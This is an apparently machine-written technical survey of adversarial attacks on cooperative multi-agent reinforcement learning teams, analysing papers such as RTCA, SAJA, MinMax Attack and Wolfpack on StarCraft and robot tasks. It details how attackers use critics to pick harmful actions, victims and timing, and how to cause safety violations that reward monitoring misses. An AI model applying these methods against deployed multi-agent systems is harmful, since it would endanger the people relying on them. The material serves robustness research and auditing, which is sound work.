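In a monotone joint value function, an agent's worst action is the one with the lowest individual value, whatever its teammates do at that step. QMIX requires only that the mixing weights are not negative, so actions can tie, but their order can never reverse. In the climbing game the true order does reverse, because column B is the worst reply to row A and column A is the worst reply to row B. A monotone mixer cannot represent both facts, however much data it is trained on. *QMIX* (2018), the paper that introduced the method, acknowledges the corresponding limit for best actions and adds that QMIX can still approximate such values more accurately than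 VDN.

The restriction matters most to an attacker who controls both agents. Suppose a strictly monotone function correctly ranks B as the worst deviation from (A, A) for each agent. Then B is each agent's lowest-valued action against every teammate action, and (B, B) has the lowest Q_tot of all nine cells. An attacker who made both agents play their lowest-valued actions would reduce the payoff from 11 to 7, but switching only one of them to B would reduce it to −30. An attacker who controlled just one agent, with the other still playing A, would correctly choose B.

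The derivation covers only simultaneous actions. What teammates did earlier can still change the ranking, because it affects what agent i has observed. Some decompositions also escape the restriction altogether. QPLEX, as Li and colleagues describe it, gives each agent a weight λ_i that depends on the joint action:

Q_tot = Σ max Q_i + Σ λ_i(h, a) · (Q_i(a_i) − max Q_i), with λ_i > 0

In the climbing game, QPLEX can fit all nine cells by giving the column agent's switch to B a large weight when the row agent plays A and a small weight when the row agent plays B. *Breakthrough the Suboptimal Stable Point in Value-Factorization-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a separate joint value network beside a mixer with positive weights. It also has the agents choose in several rounds, with each agent's network receiving the actions chosen in the previous round. An attacker could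 learn more from QPLEX's joint value function or the separate joint value network than from QMIX's mixer, but only about joint actions for which training supplied enough data.

### How overestimation grows inside a mixer

If several actions are equally good but their estimates are noisy, the highest estimate is probably too high. Pan and colleagues illustrate this with n agents with K actions each, where the estimate for every joint action is a random number between 0 and 1. The average estimate is 1/2, but the highest is K^n/(K^n + 1) on average. With five actions, that is 0.83 for one agent and 0.99 for three. The example assumes the errors of different joint actions are independent. In VDN and QMIX, the noise comes from each agent's own value function, and the bias grows roughly in proportion to the number of agents.

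Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Dual Ensembled Multiagent Q-Learning with Hypernet Regularizer*, followed the error through one learning step, starting from correct values:

1. Taking the maximum makes the target too high by Δy.
2. With learning rate α, the step raises each agent's value by 2αΔy · ∂Q_tot/∂Q_i.
3. When the mixer combines the agents' values again, it multiplies each rise by the same slope, ∂Q_tot/∂Q_i.
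4. Q_tot therefore rises by about 2αΔy · Σ (∂Q_tot/∂Q_i)², and the higher Q_tot enters the next target.

In VDN every slope is fixed at 1, so the sum of squares is n. In QMIX the slopes can grow, and tripling them multiplies the effect by nine. Because of the shape of the mixer's activation function, the slopes also tend to rise with the agents' values, so overestimation can increase the slopes and cause further overestimation.

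Pan and colleagues observed this growth in predator-prey, where QMIX's value estimates and slopes kept increasing and the team's return collapsed. Remedies from single-agent learning did not solve the problem. QMIX already used one, choosing the next action with one network and evaluating it with another. Another remedy, taking the lower of two estimates for each agent, slowed the growth of the agents' values but not of the slopes. A penalty on the slopes limited them at first, but the agents' values grew instead. VDN's estimates rose more slowly than QMIX's but still ended far too high. MADDPG, whose critic has no mixer, also overestimated, so mixing makes the problem worse but is not its only cause.

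Pan and colleagues' own method, RES (regularised softmax), makes two changes. The first penalises the squared difference between Q_tot and the discounted reward that the team went on to collect. This is equivalent to blending the collected reward into the target, with a weight of about 5% at the setting used for predator-prey. In a variant that applied the penalty only when Q_tot exceeded the collected reward, the penalty was active 94.4% of the time. The second change replaces the maximum with a weighted average over joint actions that differ from the preferred one in at most one agent's action. RES had the smallest bias of the methods they compared in predator-prey, and it beat QMIX on every SMAC map they tried. Averaging over all joint actions took twice as long and worked less well, which they attribute to unreliable estimates for joint actions with little training data.

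DEMAR, the method of Yang and colleagues, trains several copies of the networks and takes the lowest estimate from a random subset. It also penalises the weights and biases that other networks generate for the mixer, which restrains the mixer's slopes. They tested it on three particle tasks and on four SMAC maps, where they added a random number between 0 and 0.02 to every feature of the observations and the state. Even this small amount of noise caused QMIX to overestimate severely on all four maps. DEMAR was the only method that learned stably on all seven tasks. In one particle task, QMIX's slopes were orders of magnitude larger than DEMAR's. In one run of another algorithm without DEMAR, the estimate became too large for the computer to represent.

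The evidence that DEMAR improves on RES is weak. The comparison used only the softmax part of RES and left out the penalty, which Pan and colleagues had found critical for stability. DEMAR also has five settings to tune, and too strong a penalty on the mixer reduces performance.

### Divergence on offline data

With a fixed dataset, agents cannot try an overestimated action and learn that it is bad. Lee, Lee and Zhang (2026), in *A Recipe for Stable Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained critics on recordings of expert behaviour in 2ant, a simulated robot-control task with two agents. The value estimates levelled off when each agent had its own critic, and also with VDN. For every random seed, a monotone mixer made the estimates grow exponentially and the critic's error rise by several orders of magnitude. The policies also became unstable, because the size of their updates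 depended more on the scale of the values than on the differences between actions.

Lee and colleagues attribute the divergence to the mixer's slopes. In their analysis, errors grow when γ‖J‖ > 1, where J is the vector of slopes ∂Q_tot/∂Q_i and ‖J‖ is its length. This explanation is incomplete because VDN also meets this condition. Its two slopes are both 1, so ‖J‖ is √2 and γ‖J‖ exceeds 1 whenever γ is above 0.71. A more likely cause is that the mixer's slopes can grow during training, as they did in the experiments of Pan and colleagues, while VDN's stay at 1.

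VDN can also fail on some datasets. Wang and colleagues proved that an additive function can diverge without bound, but that data from the team's current policy help it converge near the optimal values. Expert recordings probably resemble such data, so 2ant may have been an easy test for VDN.

Lee and colleagues also remedied the mixer's instability fairly simply, by dividing the critic's error by the spread of its current values. This limits the size of the updates without changing the best-fitting solution. With this correction, the mixer came first or second in 17 of 24 combinations of task and training method, while VDN's additive form limited its performance.

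### Errors that mislead the team and errors that mislead an attacker

Lee and colleagues include a small game in which VDN's error hurts the team but would not hurt an attacker. One agent first chooses between a safe state, which always gives a payoff of 7, and a risky one. The risky state has the payoffs that Rashid and colleagues used to show the limits of summing per-agent values: 0 if both agents choose A, 1 if their actions differ, and 8 if both choose B. An additive fit with equal weights estimates the payoff of 8 as 6.5, so the team chooses the safe state and gets 7 instead of 8. If the team did reach the risky state, an attacker using the same fit would correctly identify A as the worst action for either agent.

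The opposite can happen in the climbing game. If each agent plays A 90% of the time and B and C 5% each, the additive fit gives 10.5 for (A, A), close to the true 11, so the team makes the right choice. An attacker who controls one agent also chooses correctly, picking B because it has the lowest estimate against A. But the lowest estimate in the whole table is −59.3, for (B, B), whose true value is 7. The estimates are good near the team's usual behaviour and mislead only an attacker who can move the team far from it.

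Yang and colleagues point out that overestimation makes all the values too high, whereas the limits of monotone mixing make some too high and others too low. If overestimation raises the value of every action in a state by about the same amount, the actions keep their order and an attacker can still find the worst one. An attacker who compares states to decide when to strike is more likely to be misled, because overestimation may be greater in some states than in others. Severe overestimation probably also changes the order of actions within a state, since QMIX's returns collapsed while its estimates kept growing.

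Correcting errors in the joint value estimates could help an attacker as well as the team. The penalty in RES ties the estimates to rewards the team collected, which should make comparisons between ordinary states more reliable, but it gives no direct evidence about joint actions the team never took. An attacker with access to a simulator could get that evidence by training a new value function on the finished team while forcing some of its members to misbehave.

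## Attacks that use the critic to choose harmful actions

An adversary who can disturb one agent's observations has to decide which action would hurt the team most, and then find a disturbance that makes the agent take it. A joint value function can help with the first task. Many attacks therefore have two stages:

1. Choose a harmful target action: b_i = argmin Q(s, a_i, a_−i), taken over agent i's actions.
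2. Search for a small perturbation that produces it: π_i(o_i + δ) = b_i, subject to |δ| ≤ ε in every component.

An adversary who controls the agent's actions directly needs only the first stage. If the actions are continuous and the adversary can read both the actors and the critic, it can also merge the stages by following the slope of Q back through the actor to the observation:

minimise Q(s, μ_i(o_i + δ), a_−i), subject to |δ| ≤ ε in every component

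The merged search considers only actions that a small perturbation can produce. The two-stage version can pick a target that the second stage fails to reach.

Both versions share a limitation. The critic estimates what happens if the agent deviates once and the team then plays normally, but most adversaries intend to interfere again at the next step. For an adversary who controls agent i throughout, the relevant quantity is

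W(s, a_i) = E[ r + γ · min W(s′, a′_i) ], with the minimum over agent i's next action

where the teammates follow their usual policies. An adversary can learn W by reinforcement learning, treating the teammates as part of the environment. This requires experience of playing with the team but no access to the team's critic.

### One compromised unit in StarCraft

Lin, Dzeparoska and colleagues (2020) compared these ways of choosing actions in an early experiment, reported in *On the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a QMIX team on the SMAC map 2s3z, where each side has two Stalkers and three Zealots, then directly controlled one Stalker's actions for 500 games with each method.

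| How the compromised Stalker acts | Average team reward | Battles won |
|---|---|---|
| Its own trained policy | 20.00 | 99.80% |
| Random available action | 11.10 | 3.40% |
| Action with the lowest Q_tot | 10.58 | 1.41% |
| Action with the lowest value in its own network | 10.52 | 1.00% |
| Adversary trained by reinforcement learning | 9.39 | 0% |

The paper's abstract gives the win rate without an attack as 98.9%, not 99.8%, but the difference is too small to affect the comparison.

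Lin and colleagues found the action with the lowest Q_tot by passing each available action's value through the mixer. Because QMIX's mixing is monotone, this is also the action with the lowest individual value, apart from ties, which explains why choosing by Q_tot and choosing by individual value did almost equally well. The gap between 1.41% and 1.00% is about seven wins against five, well within chance. The experiment therefore could not have shown any benefit from using the mixer.

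Most of the damage required no value function. Random actions lowered the team's reward by 8.9 points, or 84% of the 10.6 points lost to the trained adversary. Because the two sides are evenly matched, a team that loses the help of one unit is already likely to lose the battle, so choosing more harmful actions can lower the win rate only a little further.

The trained adversary still did better than either value-based rule. In the replays, the Stalker under the value-based rules walked out of the enemy's sight and stayed there, often outliving its team. The trained adversary also hid at first, but once its team was nearly beaten it moved towards the enemy and was usually destroyed. Sometimes it lured teammates away. Lin and colleagues point out that joint value networks learn from agents that choose their best actions, so the networks predict the team's reward poorly when an agent misbehaves.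 Even a perfectly accurate Q_tot would have the limitation described above, because it would assume that the Stalker rejoined the fight at the next step.

### Making the agent take the chosen action

Lin and colleagues then altered only the Stalker's observations instead of controlling its actions directly. When they used a standard method that pushes an agent away from its preferred action without specifying another, the team won 28.7% of its battles. Making the Stalker act at random did much more harm, so the adversary gains a lot by aiming for a particular action.

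It is hard to steer the agent towards a particular action with this kind of input, because changing one of the Stalker's 96 input numbers, such as its own health, tends to move the values of all its actions in the same direction. Lin and colleagues therefore changed two features at a time, choosing pairs that raised the target action's value and lowered the others'. They began with small changes and increased them until the agent switched actions. They also penalised the trained adversary for choosing target actions whose value was far below that of the agent's preferred action, since these were harder to induce.

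With these adjustments, the observation attack lowered the team's reward by 10.62, almost the same as the 10.65 lost when the same adversary controlled the Stalker directly. The changes added up to 8.33 on average across features that range from −1 to 1. So controlling an agent's observations can do nearly as much damage as controlling its actions, at least when the adversary can also read the agent's network.

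However, the most harmful action is not always the best target. When Lin and colleagues changed the features by a fixed, very small step, the team won only 2% of battles against an adversary that targeted the action the victim's own network valued least. The team won 83% against the trained adversary, whose targets were more harmful when reached. An adversary with limited influence over the observations may therefore do better using the victim's own network than using a more accurate estimate of harm.

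### Following the critic's slope in observations and actions

Guo, Liu and Zhou (2025), in *SAJA*, use the critic more directly. Their state-action joint attack changes what the agents observe and then also changes the actions they choose. Writing s for the agents' combined observations, the two steps are:

- minimise Q(s + δ_s, μ(s + δ_s)) over small observation changes δ_s;
- with s* = s + δ_s, minimise Q(s*, μ(s*) + δ_a) over small action changes δ_a.

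Each step follows the critic's slope for 20 iterations. To rely less on a critic that may be wrong, Guo and colleagues add a second aim, which is to move the actions as far as possible from the original ones. The quantity they maximise is

−αQ + β · ‖a′ − a‖, with α = 0.01 and β = 0.99

where a is the original joint action and a′ the altered one. The distance term adapts an attack from single-agent research that needs no critic.

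The attack was tested on predator-prey tasks, with teams trained by MADDPG and by FACMAC, an algorithm that feeds per-agent critics into a mixing network. The attack could change observations by up to 0.02 and actions, which range from −1 to 1, by up to 0.05. The largest relative loss was 9.9%, when all three agents in a FACMAC team were victims and their average reward fell from 194.66 to 175.38.

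Episode rewards had a standard deviation of about 90, but each average covers 2,500 episodes, so its standard error is only about 1.8 if the episodes are roughly independent. The fall of 19 points is therefore very unlikely to be due to chance. It is much less certain that the critic caused the fall, because random changes to observations and actions within the same limits reduced the average reward to 177.22. The difference of 1.84 between this and the full attack is smaller than its own standard error of about 2.5. With one or two victims, the full attack reduced the reward by about 3 points more than random noise did.

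On its own, the observation half of the attack lowered the reward less than random observation noise did in all 12 settings with undefended teams. This may be because the attack evaluates the critic at the false state, while the environment responds to the true one. The attack can therefore reduce Q by making the situation appear worse, without making the agents' actions more harmful. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (2020) describes a critic-based attack on single agents that avoids this problem by evaluating the induced action at the true state.

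Guo and colleagues also compared the mixed objective with each of its parts in attacks on teams trained with defences. The mixed objective produced the lowest reward in 12 of 15 settings. The distance term alone lowered the reward more than the critic alone in 10 of the 15. Adding the critic to the distance term lowered the reward by a further 2 points on average, for teams that earned between 122 and 316 without an attack. In these experiments, the critic seems to have added only a little to the damage an adversary could have done without it.

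### Why the theorem behind SAJA needs an accurate critic

Guo and colleagues offer a theorem to justify attacking one step at a time. Let V(s, a) be the true value of joint action a in state s if nobody attacks afterwards. The theorem assumes that

|Q(s, a) − V(s, a)| ≤ ε_Q for every state s and every joint action a

and concludes that the one-step attack leaves the team at most 2ε_Q/(1 − γ) better off than the best possible sequence of attacks would.

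The factor of 2 comes from two possible errors. The action with the lowest estimate may be up to ε_Q better for the team than estimated, and the worst action may be up to ε_Q worse than estimated. Either could be any action, so the error bound must hold for all actions. It must also hold for all states, because an attack can take the team to states it rarely visited in training. Critics trained on ordinary play, which covers few joint actions, are unlikely to meet this condition.

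In practice, SAJA may work under weaker conditions than the theorem requires. It changes each action by at most 0.05, while the exploration noise during training had a standard deviation of 0.1. The critic was therefore trained on many actions like those the attack produces, at least in familiar states.

The conclusion fails even for a perfect critic. Suppose one harmful action makes the team lose 2 points immediately. Another makes it lose only 1 point but leads to a state where the next attack can make it lose 10 more. A perfect critic that assumes normal play afterwards rates the first action as worse, so the one-step attack chooses it, even though the second could lead to a loss of 11 points. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that a better attacker might lead the team into such a state, but their bound would rule this out when ε_Q = 0.

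The error is that the proof drops a term as "higher-order". This term is proportional to the difference between the team's value with and without the attack, so it is as large as the effect under study. Keeping it would add up to 2γ/(1 − γ) times that difference to the bound. At γ = 0.85, as in the experiments, this is more than 11 times the damage done by the attack, which makes the bound too loose to be useful.

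### Whether defended teams are more vulnerable

Guo and colleagues suggest that a better-trained team, including one trained to resist attacks, may be more vulnerable to SAJA because its networks have more informative gradients. They tested three defences: PAAD and ATLA, which train the team against a learned attacker that alters observations, and M3DDPG, which trains it against harmful changes to other agents' actions. The results below are for MADDPG teams with all three agents attacked.

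| Team | Reward without attack | Reward under SAJA | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 134.59 | 127.26 | 5.44% |
| PAAD | 140.36 | 130.69 | 6.89% |
| M3DDPG | 136.30 | 127.37 | 6.55% |
| ATLA | 122.34 | 113.83 | 6.96% |

The defended teams lost a larger share of their reward than the undefended team, as they also did with one or two victims. But the PAAD team earned more under attack than the undefended team, and the M3DDPG team earned about the same. Only the ATLA team earned clearly less, and its reward was already 12 points lower before the attack. The defended team earned more under attack than its undefended counterpart in 11 of the 15 defended settings, which include six-agent teams trained with FACMAC.

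A developer who cares about the reward the team ends up with would therefore not conclude that PAAD made the team more vulnerable. The larger relative losses are also weak evidence for sharper slopes. The PAAD team lost 9.7 points and the undefended team lost 7.3, a difference that could easily be chance given the spread between episodes. The nine comparisons among three-agent teams all point the same way, but they are not independent because they reuse the same few baselines. The PAAD and ATLA teams also trained for 4 million steps and the undefended teams for 2 million, which further complicates the comparison.

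### Attacking a critic that predicts safety costs

Some teams must maximise reward while keeping the expected total of a safety cost below a limit. They learn a second value function, the critic Q_c(s, a_1, …, a_n), which estimates the future safety cost of a joint action. An adversary who wants to cause violations can try to choose actions that raise this estimate.

*Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* does this with a method called MinMax Attack, which also allows for the possibility that teammates will compensate. If one car in a fleet speeds up dangerously, others may brake. The attack therefore looks for actions that remain costly after the most helpful small adjustment by the uncompromised agents:

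a*_M = argmax over a_M of [ min over ν of Q_c(s, a_M, a_U + ν) ], with ‖ν_j‖ ≤ ασ_j for each agent j in U

Here M is the set of compromised agents, U is the rest of the team, and ν is the adjustment. The limit on each agent's adjustment is proportional to σ_j, the usual spread of its actions. The attack updates the target actions five times, with ten updates to the adjustment for each of these. It then perturbs each victim's observation to bring the policy's output as close as possible to the victim's target action.

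The adjustment is only a modelling device. The teammates' real policies are fixed, and the teammates can respond only when they observe the attack's effects. In a test with cars at an intersection, the attack was strongest with α between 0.04 and 0.06, a range that allows for slight compensation.

An adversary can also do more harm by choosing all the victims' actions together. Two cars might each enter an intersection safely while the other waits, but collide if both go. An adversary who evaluated one change at a time would miss the collision, but a critic that takes all the actions as inputs can in principle represent it.

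### How damage grows with the number of victims

The paper derives an upper limit on the extra safety cost when m agents are compromised:

extra cost ≤ 2m²εLc · ( p + γ/(1 − γ) )

L measures how sharply a policy can change with its input, c caps how much a single agent can affect the cost, and p is the highest probability of entering an unsafe state at the next step. The limit applies to one step of attack followed by normal play. One factor of m appears because m policies shift, and the other because each of the m actions can change the predicted cost. The paper infers that compromising more agents may be more effective than larger perturbations.

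The same assumptions give a tighter limit. Replace the clean policies with the attacked ones one agent at a time. Each replacement changes one agent's action distribution by at most Lε, and that agent alone can change the predicted cost by at most c · (p + γ/(1 − γ)). Adding up m replacements gives

extra cost ≤ 2mεLc · ( p + γ/(1 − γ) )

which grows in proportion to m, not m². The theory therefore gives no reason to expect quadratic growth from a single step of attack. The experiments do not show it clearly either. For a team trained with the algorithm WCMASAC, the attack raised the total cost per episode by 6.0, 11.6 and 19.1 with one, two and three victims. Larger perturbations did not always help, and with two or three victims the attack on this team was strongest at about ε = 0.06.

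### Why reward alone does not reveal the attack

The main test used two simulated robot hands that turn objects, with six agents controlling different parts. The environment assigned a cost of 1 whenever a particular finger moved too far. The table shows safety cost followed by task reward, with three agents compromised. "Cost critic only" is an earlier attack that raises the predicted cost without modelling compensation.

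| Training algorithm | No attack | Random noise | Cost critic only | MinMax Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAPPO-Lag | 0.0 / 618.7 | 0.0 / 597.4 | 18.6 / 623.5 | 21.4 / 626.6 |
| WCMASAC | 7.2 / 632.9 | 8.1 / 609.7 | 20.8 / 630.0 | 26.3 / 634.9 |
| MACPO | 66.1 / 526.3 | 128.8 / 497.4 | 122.6 / 528.0 | 129.8 / 537.6 |
| HASAC-Lag | 26.9 / 542.7 | 46.9 / 501.9 | 42.2 / 546.8 | 46.8 / 552.4 |

The results on MAPPO-Lag, a version of MAPPO that penalises safety costs, are the best evidence among these attacks that a critic can help an adversary. Random noise caused no violations, and neither did an attack that changed the actions as much as possible. An attack that followed the cost critic raised the cost to 18.6, and the full MinMax Attack, which also uses a compensation model, raised it to 21.4. Most of the increase therefore came from the critic. The compensation model's contribution is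 uncertain because the costs had standard deviations of more than 9.

With MACPO and HASAC-Lag, random noise caused about as many violations as MinMax Attack, but the reward fell under random noise and rose slightly under MinMax Attack. An operator who watched only the reward might notice the noise but would miss the more targeted attack.

Reward can stay high during an attack because a safety limit often requires the team to give up some reward. If the team already earns as much as it can within the limit, only policies that break the limit earn more. An attack that pushes agents over the limit may therefore recover some of the lost reward. According to the paper, this requires the compromised agents to gain more than the others lose by compensating. MAPPO-Lag's reward rose from 618.7 to 626.6, but the standard deviation is 37, so it is safer to say that the reward did not fall.

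The paper recommends monitoring safety costs as well as reward, and comparing predicted costs with observed ones. This would be easy in the robot-hand task, since the cost depends only on the position of a finger. It is harder if violations are rare or if the sensors that would detect them are compromised.

### Which attacks need the critic

SAJA and MinMax Attack both need the team's critic. SAJA also needs the actors and the agents' observations, while MinMax Attack also needs the victims' policies and the global state. Lin and colleagues' trained adversary doesn't need a critic, but it must play with the team and receive the team's rewards, and it needs access to the victim's network to design the perturbations.

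An adversary can do severe damage even without access to the team's value function or the agents' networks. In *Adversarial Attack on Black-Box Multi-Agent by Adaptive Perturbation*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) train their own adversary to choose a victim and a harmful action at each step. They also train imitations of the team's policies from recorded observations and actions, and use these to design the perturbations. On the SMAC map 8m, their attack cut a QMIX team's win rate from 100% to 0%, while the attack of Lin and colleagues left it at 32%. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the imitations, because only the newer attack could switch victims.

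Chen and colleagues call their setting strictly black-box, but while the adversary is learning, it must be able to override agents' actions and receive the true state and the team's reward. An attacker could arrange this with a good simulator and a working copy of the team, but probably not if they can only interfere with a deployed fleet.

An adversary with the same kind of access can train its own critic, as *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (2020) shows for a single agent. Because the finished policy no longer changes, the adversary can record its states, actions and rewards and fit a new action-value function Q to them. The method also trains Q to change little when its inputs change slightly, which gives the attack more reliable gradients. The paper reports that this sometimes worked much better than using the original critic,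 whose quality the adversary cannot control. For a team, the adversary would need records of every agent's actions.

The usual MAPPO critic cannot rank actions by itself, so even an adversary who has stolen everything the developer kept may need to rebuild a critic. To use MinMax Attack on an ordinary MAPPO-Lag team, for example, the adversary would probably have to train a suitable cost critic first.

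Andam and colleagues tested an attack that adds a fixed pattern of positive and negative changes to each agent's input without reading the observations. The patterns are perpendicular to one another so that the agents' views diverge. In foraging and warehouse tasks this often matched attacks based on an imitated policy, though in several StarCraft battles it was hardly better than random noise. Another of their attacks, which does read the observations, needed as few as 1,000 recorded steps, and on two StarCraft maps it came close to an attack with full access to the policy. The full-access attack only made the agents' preferred actions less likely and did not use a critic, so the comparison does not show how much a critic would have added.

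The developer is the person most likely to have the critic, the policies and a simulator, so *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* presents white-box attacks partly as a way to audit a system before deployment. MinMax Attack took about 0.6 seconds per simulated step, which is acceptable in an audit but would be too slow for attacking a robot that updates its movements many times a second.

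## Attacks that use the joint value to choose victims and timing

An adversary who can interfere only a few times has to decide which agents to attack, when to attack them, and what to make them do. These choices can matter more than the size of the disturbance because many deviations are harmless. A unit with no enemy in range loses little by moving the wrong way for one step, and teammates can often make up for a mistake. For example, *Wolfpack Adversarial Attack for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) shows wounded marines retreating in a normal battle on the SMAC map 8m while healthier ones move forward to take the enemy's fire. An attack on one marine may therefore achieve little unless it also stops the others from helping.

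### What the mixer adds to the choice of victim

A monotone mixer does not help an adversary find an agent's worst action, but it can help the adversary choose between agents. In QMIX, making agent i play its lowest-valued action lowers the joint value by roughly

drop in Q_tot ≈ (∂f_s/∂Q_i) · (Q_i(a_i) − min Q_i)

An agent's own network gives the gap in value between its chosen and worst actions, but the mixer determines the slope of the joint value with respect to that agent's value. Suppose agent 1 has a gap of 3 and a slope of 0.5, and agent 2 has a gap of 2 and a slope of 1. Multiplying gap by slope gives drops in the joint value of about 1.5 and 2, so agent 2 is the better victim even though agent 1 has the larger gap. The slopes also change with the state, so an adversary needs the mixer to compare moments in the battle.

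In VDN every slope is 1, so an attacker can compute the drop in joint value exactly from the agents' networks. The best m victims at any step are therefore the m agents with the largest gaps.

### RTCA: a search over victims and their actions

Zhou and Liu (2023), in *Robustness Testing for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, developed an early attack that chooses its own victims. At every step, their method, RTCA, looks for the set of m agents M and the actions b_M that together give the lowest joint value:

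minimise Q(s, b_M, a_−M) over M and b_M

It searches by differential evolution, a method that repeatedly recombines candidate solutions and keeps the better ones. Each candidate lists m agents and an action for each.

1. RTCA draws 400 candidates at random.
2. It combines three candidates x, y and z into a new one, x + 0.5(y − z), and exchanges some of its entries with those of an existing candidate.
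3. It keeps whichever of the two has the lower joint value, and repeats.

RTCA then changes each component of every victim's observation by up to 0.1 to make the target action more likely and the usual action less likely. The search needs only the value function's outputs, and the number of victims can change between steps without retraining.

Differential evolution seems unnecessary for the teams in these experiments. On 8m, each of the eight marines has 14 actions, which gives 112 combinations of agent and action for one victim and 5,488 for two. An adversary could evaluate them all. Differential evolution also does arithmetic on the numbers that identify agents and actions. These numbers are only labels, so it is unclear whether the method searches better than random sampling.

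### Rebuilding the value function from observed play

Zhou and Liu avoid the team's own Q_tot because developers do not deploy it and because its training assumes that every agent acts optimally, so its estimates for other actions may be wrong. RTCA instead trains a neural network as a substitute, Q̃(s, a_1, …, a_n). The network learns from states, joint actions and rewards recorded while the trained agents follow their usual policies but sometimes act at random.

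The network learns by the SARSA rule, named after the sequence state, action, reward, state, action. The rule differs from the Q-learning used by VDN and QMIX in its target:

- Q-learning: r + γ · max Q_tot(s′, a′), with the maximum over all joint actions a′;
- SARSA: r + γ · Q̃(s′, a′), where a′ is the joint action the team actually took next.

The second reason is weaker than it sounds, because a trained team nearly always takes the joint action that its Q_tot rates highest, so the two targets are based on almost the same future play. Both are calculated as if the team mostly returns to normal play after a deviation, although RTCA attacks at every step. A more important difference is probably that Q̃ comes from an ordinary network that takes the state and all the actions as inputs. It can therefore represent cases where an agent's worst action depends on what its teammates do, which VDN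 and QMIX cannot.

The phrase "observed play" also understates the access the method needs. Recordings of agents that never deviated would contain no evidence about deviations, so the adversary needs the same kind of access as in the attack of Chen and colleagues, including the ability to override agents' actions.

Zhou and Liu tested whether the substitute was worth building. The table shows the percentage of battles the attacked team won, so lower numbers mean a stronger attack.

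| Team and map | One victim, own Q_tot | One victim, rebuilt Q̃ | Two victims, own Q_tot | Two victims, rebuilt Q̃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QMIX, 8m | 74 | 84 | 35 | 29 |
| QMIX, 2s3z | 52 | 52 | 10 | 10 |
| QMIX, 3s5z | 48 | 32 | 3 | 0 |
| QMIX, 3s6z | 39 | 35 | 0 | 6 |
| VDN, 8m | 84 | 68 | 16 | 6 |
| VDN, 2s3z | 87 | 52 | 39 | 6 |
| VDN, 3s5z | 42 | 6 | 0 | 0 |

With only 32 battles per setting, the differences for QMIX could all be due to chance. For VDN, the rebuilt function was clearly better on 2s3z and 3s5z with one victim. This fits VDN's limits, since its joint value is a plain sum without the state as an input. An adversary who had stolen QMIX's mixer would have gained little by rebuilding the function.

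The rebuilt function also worked against teams other than the one it was learned from. On 8m with one victim, a function learned from the QMIX team's play cut the VDN team's win rate to 29%, while one learned from the VDN team's own play cut it only to 68%. In most other cases the two functions worked about equally well. An adversary could therefore learn the value function from one team and use it against another trained for the same task, but would still need the victims' policy networks to design the false observations.

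Choosing victims is hard in large teams. There are about 6 × 10^139 ways to choose 100 agents out of 1,000, and Li, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Vulnerable Agent Identification in Large-Scale Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, prove that finding the most damaging set is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case efficiently. Their method selects victims one at a time, using a value function that estimates how badly the team would do if the selected agents turned hostile. It learns this function from recordings of normal play, without access to the policies, and it beat the alternatives in 17 of 18 tasks. Because the recordings contain no hostile behaviour, the estimate depends on an assumed limit on how far each compromised agent can depart from its usual policy.

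### RTCA's results by number of victims

Zhou and Liu compared RTCA with attacks that picked victims at random at every step. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) pushes a victim away from its preferred action without targeting a specific alternative, while PAAD uses a learned adversary to choose a target action. Each cell gives the percentage of battles won with one victim, then with two.

| Team and map | Random noise | FGSM | PAAD | RTCA |
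|---|---|---|---|---|
| QMIX, 8m | 100 / 90 | 90 / 42 | 77 / 52 | 84 / 29 |
| QMIX, 2s3z | 100 / 94 | 65 / 13 | 87 / 10 | 52 / 10 |
| QMIX, 3s5z | 94 / 94 | 65 / 13 | 65 / 10 | 32 / 0 |
| QMIX, 3s6z | 90 / 90 | 61 / 6 | 48 / 16 | 35 / 6 |
| VDN, 8m | 100 / 94 | 68 / 16 | 87 / 23 | 68 / 6 |
| VDN, 2s3z | 94 / 90 | 45 / 3 | 48 / 3 | 52 / 6 |
| VDN, 3s5z | 74 / 87 | 42 / 3 | 52 / 3 | 6 / 0 |

RTCA's advantage was largest on 3s5z with one victim. On 8m with one victim it did no better than the best rival, perhaps because the eight marines all do the same job, so the choice of victim matters less. With two victims, FGSM and PAAD already made the team lose most battles on the other maps, so choosing victims better could do little more damage. Random noise of the same size did almost no harm, either because it rarely changed the agents' actions or because the changes did not matter.

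These results do not show how much the choice of victims contributed. RTCA chooses victims and actions together, and Zhou and Liu did not test a version that chose the worst actions for random victims. RTCA attacks throughout the battle, so the results provide no evidence about timing either.

### The Wolfpack attack

In the Wolfpack attack of Lee and colleagues, the adversary chooses which agents to attack and when. It overrides the actions of one agent, then those of the teammates that seem most likely to help that agent. It can interfere for only a few steps in each battle, usually in bursts of four.

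**The drop in Q_tot.** The attack picks an agent i at random and makes it play the action b_i that gives the lowest Q_tot, with the other agents' actions held fixed. The estimated loss is

ΔQ_tot = Q_tot(s, a) − Q_tot(s, b_i, a_−i)

**The credit-assignment gradient.** Next, the attack calculates how a learning step that reduced this loss would change each teammate's value:

Q′_j = Q_j − α · ∂ΔQ_tot/∂Q_j, for every teammate j

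where α is the learning rate. Lee and colleagues interpret a large change as a sign that the teammate will adjust its behaviour to help the victim.

**The divergence score.** The attack turns each teammate's old and new values into probabilities with the softmax function, which gives higher-valued actions higher probabilities. It then measures how different the two sets of probabilities are, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

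score_j = D_KL( softmax(Q_j) ‖ softmax(Q′_j) )

The attack chooses the m teammates with the highest scores as its next victims. For three steps, it makes each of them play the action with the lowest Q_tot.

**The planner.** To choose when to start, the attack adds up the expected losses over all four steps:

ΔQ_WP(t) = ΔQ_tot(t) + ΔQ_tot(t+1) + ΔQ_tot(t+2) + ΔQ_tot(t+3)

A Transformer, a type of neural network suited to sequences, learns from recorded play to predict the coming states and observations. The attack can then estimate ΔQ_WP for each of the next 20 possible starting steps without playing them out. It starts immediately with probability

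exp(ΔQ_WP(t)/T) / Σ exp(ΔQ_WP(l)/T), summed over the 20 starting steps l

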